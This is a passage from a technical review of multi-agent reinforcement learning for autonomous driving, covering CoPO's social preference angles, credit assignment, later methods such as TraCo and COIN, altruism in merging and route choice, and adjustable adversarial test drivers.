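All of CoPO's networks, including the value functions, receive only the car's own observation. Peng, Li and colleagues also tried value functions that took in the states of nearby cars. Success fell and training became unstable in some scenes, which they attributed to the constantly changing set of neighbours.

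### The outer loop

The outer loop scores the traffic by J_G, the sum of all cars' own rewards over the whole run, which excludes the social term. A cooperative angle is worth keeping only if it leads to more progress and fewer crashes across the population.

The angle distribution affects J_G indirectly. It changes the training reward, the training reward changes the policy, and the policy changes the traffic. Write Φ for the pair (φ_μ, φ_σ), θ for the policy's parameters before an inner update and θ′ for the parameters after it. By the chain rule,

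∇_Φ J_G = ∇_θ′ J_G × ∇_Φ θ′

The gradient ∇_θ′ J_G is the direction in which the policy would have to change to raise the whole population's reward. A third value function, trained on the average reward of all cars in the scene, supplies the estimate. The factor ∇_Φ θ′ is how the inner update itself would have differed with slightly different angles. Since the inner update is approximately θ′ = θ + α · ∇_θ J_C, with α the learning rate,

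∇_Φ θ′ ≈ α × average of [∇_θ log π(a | o) × ∇_Φ A_C]

where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy picks action a given observation o. For a single car, the derivative of A_C with respect to its angle is −sin φ · A_I + cos φ · A_N. At 0°, where CoPO starts, this is simply A_N. So at the beginning the outer loop compares two directions of change in the policy, the one that helps neighbours and the one that helps everybody. If they point roughly the same way, it raises the mean angle. If they point in opposite ways, it lowers the mean and the drivers become competitive.

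This calculation covers only the next policy update. It doesn't account for how the other drivers will adapt over the following thousand updates, for example by learning to exploit drivers who yield.

In each training iteration, the simulator runs 1,024 steps of traffic, each a fifth of a second long, and gives each new car an angle drawn from the current distribution. The algorithm then makes five passes over this data to update the policy and the value functions, and five more to update φ_μ and φ_σ. The distribution's mean starts at 0 and its standard deviation at 0.1. A full run takes about a million steps, equal to 55 hours of traffic, or more than 2,000 hours of driving summed over all the cars.

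In those runs the mean angle rose gradually, at a speed that differed between scenes, and the standard deviation shrank. The outer loop searches for the angle at which this network, with this reward and this 10-metre radius, gets the most cars to their destinations. It uses no data about people, so the rise in the angle doesn't show that good drivers are prosocial. People in the psychological tests varied widely, whereas CoPO moves towards a population of drivers with nearly the same angle, because less variety gave a higher total reward.

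The method also ends up with few competitive drivers, even though its formula allows angles down to −90°. Once the mean is two standard deviations above zero, only about 2% of cars draw a negative angle. Someone who wants competitive drivers in a simulation has to set the distribution by hand.

### CoPO's results

Peng, Li and colleagues tested CoPO in five MetaDrive scenes: a roundabout, an intersection without traffic lights, a toll plaza, a bottleneck and a car park. Each car got a random start and a destination. A car that crashed or left the road stayed where it was for two seconds as an obstacle, and a new car entered the scene as soon as another finished or failed. The researchers ran each method with eight random seeds.

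The 2021 paper compares its method mainly with independent learners, which are neutral drivers trained by PPO on their own reward alone. It also tests curriculum learning, in which the same neutral drivers train with a quarter of the cars at first and gradually move up to the full number. The table gives success rates in per cent from that paper and from a re-run that MetaDrive's developers published for version 0.2.5 of the simulator.

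| Scene | Cars at start | Independent, 2021 | CoPO, 2021 | Independent, re-run | Curriculum, re-run | CoPO, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 30 | 60.5 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 75.7 | 79.5 |
| Roundabout | 40 | 70.8 | 73.7 | 66.4 | 72.3 | 72.8 |
| Bottleneck | 20 | 72.4 | 79.7 | 24.0 | 60.6 | 47.4 |
| Toll plaza | 40 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 4.4 | 37.3 | 27.2 |
| Car park | 10 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 17.0 | 21.3 | 19.5 |

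In 2021, CoPO led in every environment tested, but its lead was large only at the intersection, where it was 18 points. Cars there constantly have to settle who goes first. Independent learners rushed into the middle and jammed it, while CoPO's cars more often held back. At the roundabout, the lead was 3 points, which is less than twice the standard error if the published spreads are standard deviations across seeds.

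The re-run supports CoPO's lead at the intersection, though the lead is smaller, at 8 points. It does not support a general lead, because the curriculum of neutral drivers scored higher than CoPO at the bottleneck, the toll plaza and the car park. Results at the bottleneck and the toll plaza varied by about 20 points or more between seeds, so the order there could be chance. The independent learners' score at the toll plaza fell from 83% to 4%, which shows how much results depend on the simulator. In decisionforce's *Code for Coordinated Policy Optimization*, CoPO's public code repository, the developers acknowledge that performance varies largely with changes in MetaDrive. Success rates are therefore comparable only within one version of MetaDrive.

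The re-run also uses each seed's best success rate during training. This inflates every method's score, especially those of unstable methods, because a score that swings widely has a higher peak. Liu, Jing and colleagues object to this practice and average over the eight seeds instead.

To see what the outer loop contributes, Peng, Li and colleagues trained the same drivers with the angle distribution frozen at mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. At the intersection these drivers reached 70%, compared with 60% for independent learners and 79% for full CoPO, so about half of CoPO's gain there did not require adjusting the angles. At the toll plaza, though, they reached 60%, below the independent learners' 83%. A distribution centred on zero gives half the cars a slightly negative weight, which may hurt performance where cars have to queue, but the experiment is not enough to confirm this.

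The researchers also tested whether the drivers had merely adapted to each other, by replacing a quarter, half or three-quarters of the cars with rule-based ones that used IDM and a lane-changing rule. With a quarter replaced at the toll plaza, the success rate fell from 83% to 44% in the independent learners' traffic but stayed at 86% in CoPO's. CoPO was also robust at the intersection. Peng, Li and colleagues credit the varied angles in training, which expose each driver to different kinds of partner. In the car park, however, replacing three-quarters of the cars reduced CoPO's success rate to 39% and the independent learners' to 50%.

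CoPO's cars yield, queue and even reverse to make room for others, but they also cut in and rush, so a positive average angle doesn't make traffic uniformly polite. Yielding may also be self-interested. Peng, Li and colleagues note that giving way delays a driver at first but benefits that driver in the long run, since a crash ends the trip.

### Why a fully shared reward fails

As the previous section described, no car reached its destination when Peng, Li and colleagues trained every car directly on the average reward of all cars. This method seems simpler if the goal is for the whole population to do well, but it makes it hard to work out how much of a shared result each agent's own action caused, a problem called credit assignment.

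Suppose n cars are each trained on the average of their rewards, which vary independently and by similar amounts. If one car's good decision earns it δ extra points, the average rises by only δ/n. The other n − 1 cars' rewards move the average up and down by about σ√(n − 1)/n, where σ is the typical variation in one car's reward. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore √(n − 1) times smaller than if the car were trained on its own reward. The data needed to detect a signal grows with the square of that factor, so learning with 40 cars takes about 39 times as much experience. Peng, Li and colleagues trained every method for the same million steps.

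Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because the car park had only ten cars at the start and still scored 0%. A shared reward also weakens a car's incentive to finish its trip. With MetaDrive's default reward, a car that arrives earns 10 points, which adds 1 point to the average over ten cars, and then it stops collecting reward. If it parks instead while the other nine each cover a metre per step, it collects about 0.9 points per step, so after two steps it has received more than it would have by arriving. *COIN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as "lazy agents", which earn a high global reward from other agents' better actions.

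The same flaw affects the argument behind CoPO's outer loop. Peng, Li and colleagues credit each car with the average reward of all active cars for as long as it is in the scene. They prove that these credits add up to the population's total reward, and conclude that the total is at its maximum if each car maximises its own credit. That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose nine moving cars earn 1 point each and one parked car earns nothing. All ten receive a credit of 0.9. If the parked car leaves, the other nine receive 1 each, and the total is 9 in both cases. The parked car therefore raises its own credit by staying and lowers the others', without adding to the total. This probably does little harm in the outer loop, which uses the credits only to adjust two numbers, while each car's own reward still gives it a reason to arrive.

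### Choosing a partner and isolating a driver's effect

CoPO eases the credit problem by averaging only over nearby cars, but an average over ten neighbours still dilutes a benefit to one of them. *Socially-Attentive Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Self-Driving System* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by pairing each car with a single partner. An attention module, a network component that learns how much weight to give each input, selects the road user with which the car is interacting most. The method then combines the two cars' objectives using a social preference that it estimates from what they observe, so the preference can change from moment to moment, whereas a CoPO driver keeps one angle for its whole trip. In the merge example, a driver yielded at a much smaller angle when only the merging car's gain counted than when the gain was averaged over ten cars. Zhang and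 colleagues object that considering one pair at a time misses interactions among several cars, such as a queue forming behind the driver who yields.

TraCo, from Liu, Jing and colleagues, changes what counts as a contribution. It adds a virtual traffic coordinator, a network that takes in the observations of the cars around a driver and sends that driver an "order", a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. The driver acts on its own observation and the order together. A central value function, Q_tot, estimates the total future reward of the nearby cars for any combination of actions. The algorithm calls it twice:

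A_D = Q_tot(action with the order) − Q_tot(action without the order)

A = A_own + α · A_D

Both estimates use the same actions for the other cars, so anything the driver doesn't affect cancels out. If Q_tot is 120 when the driver brakes as ordered and 117 when it does what it would have done anyway, the driver gets 3 points of credit. If both estimates are 40 points higher because the other cars are having an easy trip, the credit is still 3. The weight α has the same role as tan φ in the standard formula, but it multiplies only the driver's effect on the group. The accuracy of the credit depends on Q_tot, which has to estimate the result of an action the car did not take.

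Liu, Jing and colleagues report that TraCo has higher success than CoPO and independent learners at the bottleneck, the toll plaza and the car park, and about the same at the intersection. But TraCo's drivers need the coordinator's orders while they drive, and these orders depend on what the surrounding cars observe. A simulator can pass this information along directly, while real cars would need a radio link. The researchers also concede that the vehicles still don't replicate real driving, which they attribute to the random exploration of reinforcement learning.

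Two more recent methods, also in MetaDrive, combine neighbours' rewards with other ways of learning to coordinate. In *Mixed Motivation Driven Social Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) have each car learn to pursue its own interest quickly, and they add a social objective made from the car's own and its neighbours' rewards. They report better success, safety and efficiency than earlier methods.

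In *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) give each car the reward (1 − λ) · own + λ · sum of neighbours' rewards, where the neighbours are the cars within communication range. For a single neighbour, λ = 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 14°. Because the neighbours' rewards are summed, the same λ acts like 60° when an action affects seven neighbours equally. The cars also learn to exchange messages. In one version they do so only during training, while each car's network learns to reconstruct the messages' information from the car's own observation. Lee and colleagues dropped the messages after training because cars that rely on them do worse when communication is poor. In a small traffic-junction test, limited bandwidth cut the performance of cars that relied on messages by 10 to 30%, and corrupted messages cut it by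 about 60%.

With 8 cars at the intersection, both versions scored 97 to 98%, and an ordinary method with a central value function scored 97.7%. In denser traffic, with 48 cars, the version that kept its messages reached 91% and the version without them 87%, while the ordinary method fell to 34%. Lee and colleagues did not compare their method with CoPO or vary λ in these tests, so the results are evidence for learned communication but provide little evidence about the social term.

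### What has improved on CoPO since 2021

Zhang and colleagues give the most useful comparison, because they re-ran CoPO with its official code alongside later methods. They trained each method eight times and tested each policy in 20 episodes. The table shows success rates in per cent. TD3 is a reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike PPO, stores and reuses old experience, which lets it learn more from the same amount of driving.

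| Method | Intersection | Roundabout | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 70.0 | 67.0 | 71.5 |
| CoPO | 75.2 | 69.0 | 70.6 |
| TraCo | 73.1 | 72.1 | 86.4 |
| Independent TD3 | 72.7 | 81.1 | 87.9 |
| COIN | 88.8 | 90.7 | 96.3 |

CoPO's lead over independent PPO shrinks to 5 points at the intersection and disappears at the bottleneck. Independent TD3 drivers are neutral, yet they beat CoPO by 12 points at the roundabout and 17 at the bottleneck, so changing the learning algorithm helped more there than adding concern for others. The TD3 result also casts doubt on TraCo's score at the bottleneck, since Zhang and colleagues ran TraCo on TD3 and it did slightly worse than TD3 alone. CoPO beat TD3 only at the intersection, by 2.5 points, and its cars took longer to arrive there.

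COIN, Zhang and colleagues' method, trains each car on the sum of its own reward and the average reward of all cars in the scene. That average gave 0% when Peng, Li and colleagues used it alone. It works in COIN, where it is one of two terms, each with its own value function. The global value function takes in every car's state and action. One part of this function models how the cars in each pair affect each other, and another uses attention to weigh all the cars. At the intersection, 3.9% of COIN's cars collided, compared with 16.4% of CoPO's.

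Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to subtracting a counterfactual baseline from the global value. The baseline is a second estimate that leaves out the driver's own action. As they write the formula, it cannot affect the driver's training, because TD3 improves the policy by following the slope of the estimated value with respect to the driver's action, and subtracting a term that doesn't depend on that action leaves the slope unchanged. The better credit assignment more likely comes from the value function itself, which estimates how the global reward changes when one car's action changes and the others' stay fixed.

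COIN's ablations support the same conclusion. Without the pairwise and attention components, COIN fell to 67.6% at the intersection, below independent TD3's 72.7%. So adding the global reward helped only when the value function was good enough to trace each car's effect. The result also qualifies the finding by Peng, Li and colleagues that value functions with information about other cars make training less stable. They had joined or averaged the neighbours' states, and attention copes better with a changing set of cars.

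COIN gives every car the same fixed mix of its own reward and the global reward, with no preference angle to adjust, so a user cannot make it produce a more competitive driver. Its cars may also move abruptly or drift from their lanes, because training sets no explicit limits based on vehicle dynamics. COIN is clearly the better method for getting cars to their destinations, but a tester who wants drivers with different social preferences would still need a policy conditioned on preference, like CoPO's.

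Another improvement is to enforce safety outside the reward. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes drivers trained this way in similar scenes. A control barrier function measures how far a car is from an unsafe state, and a control layer permits only actions that keep this measure at or above zero. The researchers report a near-perfect safety rate during training at merges, roundabouts and intersections. Such a layer could also help when drivers are trained with a preference angle. Competitive drivers put a negative weight on others' reward, which can cancel the penalty for crashing into them. With the layer, a competitive driver could still gain from delaying a neighbour, but the layer would block the collision whatever the reward.

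## Do drivers that care about others produce better traffic than neutral ones?

Cooperative drivers produce better traffic than neutral ones in some scenes but not in others, depending mainly on whether the drivers' goals conflict. Neutral drivers already avoid each other and often give way, so cooperative drivers can only do better where that is not enough.

### What neutral drivers do without a social term

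Whether a neutral driver gives way depends partly on how likely the other car is to brake. Suppose the driver loses 20 points in a crash and 1 point by waiting. If the other car fails to brake one time in ten, going first loses 2 points on average, so the driver waits. If it fails to brake one time in forty, the average loss is only half a point, so the driver goes first. In self-play the other cars run the same policy, so training also determines how often they brake, and neutral drivers can become more or less likely to give way as they learn.

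In *Microscopic Traffic Simulation by Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacchiani, Molinari and Patander (2019) trained up to six cars at a time on a simulated single-lane roundabout with three entries, and called the way the cars interacted "implicit negotiation". Each car could only accelerate, brake or hold its speed. It earned 1 point for reaching the end of its exit lane and lost 1 for crashing or running out of time. It also lost 0.05 points for entering in front of a car already on the roundabout, so the cars' yielding did not come from the crash penalty alone. With cautious settings, the trained cars completed nearly every trip.

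Each car's network also received the distance left to its goal and the share of the time limit it had used up. After training, the researchers set the time input by hand. Cars with plenty of time left drove more slowly and crashed less, while cars that were nearly out of time drove faster and crashed more. The reward had not changed and the weight on other drivers was zero throughout, so a neutral driver can look considerate when it has time to spare.

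Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used a simpler reward with no penalty for failing to yield. An agent earned 1 point for getting within two metres of its goal, and lost 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. One shared policy controlled up to 64 agents per scene, in nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. Training took two billion steps, or about a day on a single graphics processor. In 10,000 scenes not used in training, 99.81% of agents reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. The best imitation models of 2024 collided in 5 to 6% of scenarios, but that figure counts scenarios rather than agents, so the two collision rates are not strictly comparable.

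However, these scenes contain little conflict of interest. Each agent's goal is the place its human counterpart had reached when the recording stopped, so all the agents can arrive without a collision, as the human drivers did. Agents disappear when they arrive, so they cannot block anyone afterwards. An agent that lets another go first usually loses very little, provided it still arrives within the nine seconds. Only about 0.2% of agents fail to arrive, so a social reward term could hardly improve the result.

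Neutral drivers can also improve traffic flow. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, simulated a one-kilometre, three-lane ring road with a quarter, half or three-quarters of the cars automated. IDM set every car's speed, and the automated cars learned only when to change lanes. Their reward was their own speed minus a penalty for each lane change. Compared with the simulator's standard lane-changing rule, maximum flow rose by 90, 130 and 98 vehicles per hour per lane at those three shares, respectively. A lane in this simulation probably carries around 2,000 vehicles an hour, so the largest gain is roughly 6%.

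The gain came from how the cars arranged themselves. Chen and colleagues assumed that an automated car keeps a headway of 1 second behind another automated car and 1.25 seconds behind a human-driven car, while human drivers always keep 1.5 seconds. Automated cars therefore take up less road when they follow one another. The trained cars changed lanes less often and gathered into platoons, mostly in the middle and left lanes, and more of the human-driven cars moved to the right. The researchers estimated that human drivers received about 65% of the benefit.

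This is good evidence that self-interested drivers can help everyone when the same arrangement suits them all, but it has two weaknesses. First, the reward is not purely selfish, because Chen and colleagues included the lane-change penalty partly to account for how lane changes affect surrounding traffic. Second, in some settings one class of vehicle could average up to 4% below its baseline speed, which the researchers treat as an acceptable margin.

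### Merging when somebody has to slow down

Neutral drivers do worse than drivers that care about others when one driver can succeed only if another gives something up. For example, CoPO's gain over independent learners was most reliable at the intersection without traffic lights, where some cars must yield. The on-ramp is a clearer example, and *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* used it as its main test of cooperative driving.

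In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, four learned cars share a motorway with 20 rule-based cars that stand in for human drivers. One car has to merge from a ramp that ends in a barrier, and it crashes if it fails to merge because cars cannot stop in this simulation. The rule-based cars follow IDM with a time headway of only 0.5 seconds and a standstill distance of 1 metre. At 25 metres per second their desired gap is 13.5 metres, which would leave a five-metre merging car about four metres at each end. IDM cars never open a gap for a car on the ramp, so the learned cars have to do it.

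The learned cars' reward follows the standard formula but separates concern for other automated cars, which the researchers call cooperation, from concern for human-driven cars, which they call sympathy. They trained neutral cars, cars with cooperation only, and cars with both, and tested each policy on 2,000 new episodes.

When the merging car was human-driven, most merges failed if the learned cars were neutral, and most also failed if they cared only about other automated cars. With both kinds of concern, 12.2% failed. The researchers also tried giving both kinds of concern to only one of the four learned cars:

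| Cars with concern for others | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334 m |
| One | 74.4% | 74.5% | 269 m |

Opening the gap takes several cars, so one considerate car is not enough. In one example, a learned car slows down to hold back the traffic behind it and then moves left, while the other learned cars accelerate to lengthen the space in front. Accelerating reduces those cars' reward, so neutral cars would have no reason to do it.

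Although cooperative drivers can slow a whole queue for one car, both human-driven and automated cars travelled farther on average with cooperative drivers than with neutral ones. Part of that gain probably comes from fewer crashes, since a crashed car stops moving.

The experiment shows that concern for others can make a merge that usually fails usually succeed, but not how often such situations occur. The researchers designed the scene so that merging required cooperation, and left out starting positions that made it trivial or impossible. They also gave the considerate cars a bonus when the merge succeeded, and report that this bonus influenced training about ten times as much as the other reward terms. The considerate cars were therefore trained on almost the same event that the test counts, while the neutral cars got no bonus because theirs was multiplied by sin 0°, which is zero. General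 concern for other cars' speed and comfort, without the bonus, might have achieved much less.

The same research group then varied the human drivers. In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, four learned cars drive among 18 rule-based ones, and a human-driven car has to merge onto or leave the motorway. The rule-based drivers are aggressive, moderate or conservative, with headways of 0.5, 1 and 3 seconds and lane-change politeness values of 0, 0.3 and 1, respectively. All the learned cars have a safety check that replaces any action leading to an imminent collision, so the altruistic and neutral cars differ only in their reward.

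Altruism helped more when the human drivers were more aggressive, both in avoiding crashes and in distance travelled. The gap each driver wants to the car ahead explains much of this. At 30 metres per second, an aggressive driver wants 16 metres, while a conservative driver wants 96 metres, which leaves room for anyone to merge. An altruistic car therefore has hardly any conflict to resolve among conservative drivers.

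The researchers also varied the drivers' car-following and lane-changing settings separately. Altruism helped more as either became more aggressive, but the car-following settings had the larger effect. Politeness is one of the lane-changing settings, so the benefit of an altruistic car depended more on how closely other drivers followed than on how polite they were. The researchers suggest that car-following mattered more because merging and exiting involve more speeding up and slowing down than changing lanes.

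Altruistic behavior learned in one kind of traffic also did not always carry over to another. Altruistic cars trained among conservative drivers performed worst when tested among aggressive ones. The researchers attribute this to the learned cars relying on conservative drivers to make room. Cars trained among moderate drivers, or among a mixture of all three types, adapted best.

Neither study included real drivers. If people slow down for merging cars more often than IDM does, the automated cars' altruism would help less than these results suggest.

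### Altruism in route choice

The merging studies involve a few cars over a few seconds. Altruism could also matter when hundreds of drivers choose routes across a town, because each additional car on a road delays the others. The best-known results for altruism in this setting are poor.

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in the small Hungarian town of Csömör. Each driver makes the same trip every day and chooses among three routes. For the first 1,000 simulated days, all the drivers were human, modelled as learning from experience which route is fastest. The researchers then replaced 377 of them with automated cars that used reinforcement learning. The human drivers stopped learning for 3,000 days while the automated cars trained, and then both groups adapted to each other for another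 2,000.

The experiment had six versions, one for each attitude, which differed only in what the automated cars' reward counted. The table shows the change in average travel time from the end of the all-human period to the end of the simulation, so a negative number means shorter trips.

| Attitude | What the reward counts | Automated cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
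| Collaborative | half own time, half automated cars' average | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Social | half own time, half everyone's average | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | twice own time, minus human drivers' average | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic | everyone's average | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | minus human drivers' average | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The altruistic cars took 23% longer to arrive and saved human drivers almost no time. They were rewarded for reducing everyone's average travel time, but they increased it by 7%, while the selfish cars reduced it by 1%. The altruistic cars had the same routes available and would have earned more reward by choosing as the selfish cars did. They failed to learn the behaviour their reward favoured, so the result doesn't show that altruism is bad for traffic. Akman and colleagues also take the unsteady rewards during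 training as a sign that the behaviour was hard to learn.

The difficulty is the credit assignment problem from the previous section. A car's reward was based on the average travel time of trips that began within five minutes of its own, which means around 200 cars in an hour with 1,200 trips. Suppose a detour adds 20 seconds to a car's trip and saves the others 60 seconds in total. The net gain of 40 seconds changes the average by 0.2 seconds, far less than it varies from day to day as other cars try different routes. Each car made one choice a day and learned only from its own experience, so it had 5,000 noisy examples.

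The same arithmetic explains why the "social" cars behaved almost exactly like the selfish ones. Half of their reward was an average over about 200 cars, so each other car counted about 1/200 as much as the car itself. If others' rewards are summed instead of averaged, this weight corresponds to a preference angle of about 0.3°. The competitive cars differed little from the selfish ones for the same reason. Four of the six attitudes were therefore nearly the same in practice, so the experiment provides little evidence about moderate concern for others.

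### Rewarding a car for the difference it makes

Two later studies, from the same university as Akman and colleagues' work, changed the learning signal. Instead of an average, they used marginal cost, which is the extra travel time that a car causes everyone else. The reward is

reward = −own travel time − β × marginal cost

where β is the weight on others. To find a car's marginal cost, the simulator runs the same day again without that car, keeps every other car's route and departure time fixed, and compares the others' travel times.

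When β is 1, the two terms add up to the total travel time of all the cars with this car present, minus the total without it. The car cannot affect the second total, so its reward is highest when it chooses the route that makes the first one shortest. Akman and colleagues' altruistic cars should, in principle, have picked the same route, but the rerun removes the delays that this car did not cause. In the detour example, the rerun shows the full 60 seconds that the others save, while the average changed by only 0.2 seconds, too little to distinguish from the noise.

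In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this reward with three learning algorithms on a toy network with two routes. One route is shorter, but its cars have to yield at the junction, and the other is slightly longer and has priority. With selfish rewards, trips averaged 62 to 66 seconds for automated cars and 64 to 70 seconds for human drivers. When the reward included the car's effect on all other drivers, the averages fell to 58 to 59 seconds for automated cars and 51 to 52 seconds for human drivers.

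In this network, unusually, the best outcome for each driver is also the best for the system as a whole. Selfish cars had no reason to avoid this outcome, but learned too slowly to find it. The marginal cost therefore helped by making learning easier, and the result does not show that anyone had to make a sacrifice. The researchers found a similar improvement in a real network, Saint-Arnoult, with half the cars automated.

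Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, used real road networks, including that of the German city of Ingolstadt. When 40% of the cars there were automated and selfish, other vehicles' travel times rose by 1.7%. The rise was 1.1% when the automated cars' reward included marginal cost. The automated cars' own trips were also shorter than under selfish routing, because these cars make up much of one another's traffic and benefit when the others avoid causing delays.

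The social term removed about a third of the harm to human drivers, who were still worse off than before the automated cars arrived. A larger weight on that term helped them further, but it lengthened the automated cars' trips and could slow the whole system. The formula suggests this happens because a car at β = 2 would accept a detour that adds three minutes to its own trip to save the others two in total. The saving counts double, as four minutes, so the detour is accepted even though total travel time rises by a minute.

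The method needs a separate rerun of every day for each automated car, which adds four million simulations with 400 automated cars and 10,000 days of training. To reduce this computation, the researchers ranked the cars by how much the total travel time varied with their choice of route, and calculated marginal cost only for those with the most influence. The other cars stayed selfish, and the results were similar.

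### Who bears the delay at a ramp

A model of a motorway ramp avoids the learning problem altogether. Paul, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps*, studied a short stretch of motorway where entering and leaving cars have to cross. Drivers who are passing through in the lane beside the ramps can stay in that lane or move over to avoid the conflict. Each of 1,000 simulated vehicles adjusts its probability of staying in small steps, according to which choice costs it less. This is a rule from evolutionary game theory and not reinforcement learning. The cost of each choice for an altruistic car is

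cos θ × own delay + sin θ × marginal delay for all traffic

where θ is the preference angle. The formula supplies the marginal delay directly, so a car does not have to discover its own effect by trial and error.

In the cases the researchers studied, too few selfish drivers stay in the lane, and the total delay would be lower if more of them did. A small number of altruistic cars makes no difference. Suppose that 40% of drivers stay when everyone is selfish, and that the total delay is lowest when 60% stay. If 20% of the cars are altruistic and all of them stay, the lane gets busier and some selfish drivers move over until the delay is the same for both choices again. The share that stays is still 40%. Once more than 40% of the cars are altruistic, all the selfish drivers have moved over, and each additional altruistic car lowers the total delay until the share reaches 60%. More altruistic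 cars beyond that don't help.

The simulated vehicles followed this three-stage pattern closely. When the altruistic cars had only noisy estimates of the traffic, they had to make up a larger share of it before delays fell, but they reached the same optimum. A fleet with varied angles behaved much like a fleet with one angle. For example, if half the cars have an angle of 30° and half 90°, the formula treats them as if they all had 60°, with slightly less influence on the traffic.

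Altruism disadvantages the cars that stay, because they absorb the delay in the conflict zone. Paul and colleagues measured how unequally vehicles shared the costs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every vehicle bears the same cost and approaches 1 when a single vehicle bears all of it. The coefficient was about 0.014 for a fully altruistic fleet and 0.009 for fleets with mixed angles. This fits the worry that full altruism shifts delay onto some vehicles, but the effect is small. The costs of two randomly chosen vehicles differ on average by about 2.8% of the mean cost in the fully altruistic fleet, compared with 1.8% in the mixed fleets.

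### How much concern is enough

Full altruism did well in the ramp model, but no single degree of concern for others gives the best traffic in every setting. This is partly because researchers use "altruistic" for two different things. In the ramp model and in Akman and colleagues' study, a fully altruistic car minimises everyone's delay, including its own. Under the standard formula, a fully altruistic driver, at 90°, ignores its own reward.

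A driver that counts itself equally with everyone else makes a sacrifice only when others gain more than it loses. Under the standard formula, this driver has an angle of 45°, if its reward adds up the others' rewards. A driver with a smaller angle misses some worthwhile sacrifices, and one with a larger angle makes some in which it loses more than others gain. In the merging experiment, the researchers trained cars at angles from 0° to 90°, and an intermediate angle led to the fewest crashes and failed merges.

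Too much concern for others can also create conflict. Suppose two cars meet at a gap between parked vehicles, where the first to go through earns 10 points and the second earns 8. For a driver at angle φ, going first is worth 10 cos φ + 8 sin φ and going second 8 cos φ + 10 sin φ. Below 45° both drivers would rather go first, and who backs down depends on the risk of a crash. Above 45° both would rather go second, so each waits for the other, and a population of very altruistic drivers can jam a street as effectively as a selfish one.

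It also matters whose reward the term counts, but only when the groups on the road have different interests. In the toy network with two routes, Psarou and colleagues trained automated cars to consider only other automated cars. Human drivers' trips were as short as when the reward counted everyone, at 51 to 52 seconds, because all the cars met at the same junction and reducing delays for one group reduced them for the other. At the on-ramp, cars that considered only other automated cars had no reason to open a gap for a human driver, and most merges failed.

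## When does competitive driving become an attack?

A competitive driver becomes an attacker gradually, with no particular angle separating the two. Both are rewarded when another car does badly. They differ in how much the driver's own trip still counts and in whether the negative weight applies to all nearby vehicles or to one chosen vehicle.

### One scale for competition and attack

Researchers who build attackers usually write the objective without angles:

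attacker's reward = −(ego vehicle's reward) + α × own reward

The weight α is zero or more and sets how much the attacker cares about its own driving. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow*, a different team from the one behind COIN, showed that this is the standard social reward formula in another notation. Dividing everything by √(1 + α²) leaves the ranking of the attacker's options unchanged and gives

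cos φ × own reward + sin φ × ego vehicle's reward, with φ = −arctan(1/α)

| α | Preference angle towards the ego vehicle | Own points the driver will give up to cost the ego vehicle one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14° | 0.25 |
| 1 | −45° | 1 |
| 0.25 | −76° | 4 |
| 0 | −90° | any number |

An attacker with α = 1 has the same preference as the psychologists' competitive person. In the merge example, the driver started to block below about −14°, so an attacker with α just under 4 would also block. *Generative Modeling for Adversarial Lane-Change Scenarios* (2025) describes driving as more competitive and antagonistic as the angle approaches −90°, and Tian and colleagues treat cooperative and highly adversarial driving as two ends of one range.

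The remaining difference between a competitive driver and an attacker is whom they target. A competitive driver usually puts its negative weight on the average reward of its neighbours, so the more neighbours there are, the less it gains by harming any one of them. With ten cars in the average, the driver in the merge example blocks only when its angle is below −68°. An attacker puts its negative weight on the ego vehicle alone, so its incentive to harm that vehicle doesn't shrink as traffic gets denser.

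Having one target also gives the attackers a common interest, since they all gain when the ego vehicle fails, whichever of them causes it. Competitive drivers, by contrast, get in each other's way as much as in the ego vehicle's.

### Turning one attacker up and down

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, trained a single car that a tester can move along this scale. Its reward is

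sin ψ × disruption + cos ψ × own efficiency + penalties and collision reward

where ψ runs from 0° to 90°, and a larger ψ plays the part of a more negative φ. The match is loose, because "disruption" is a hand-written list and not the ego vehicle's reward with its sign reversed. The car earns points when the ego vehicle nearly stops, when it sits in the ego vehicle's path, and when it brakes hard close by. It can only slow down, cruise or speed up.

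The network takes ψ as an input, and the researchers trained it at five values. The table shows how often, in per cent, the same rule-based ego vehicle completed its task.

| ψ | Intersection | Highway | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9° | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 27° | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 45° | 72 | 58 | 92 |
| 63° | 0 | 46 | 82 |
| 81° | 0 | 34 | 84 |

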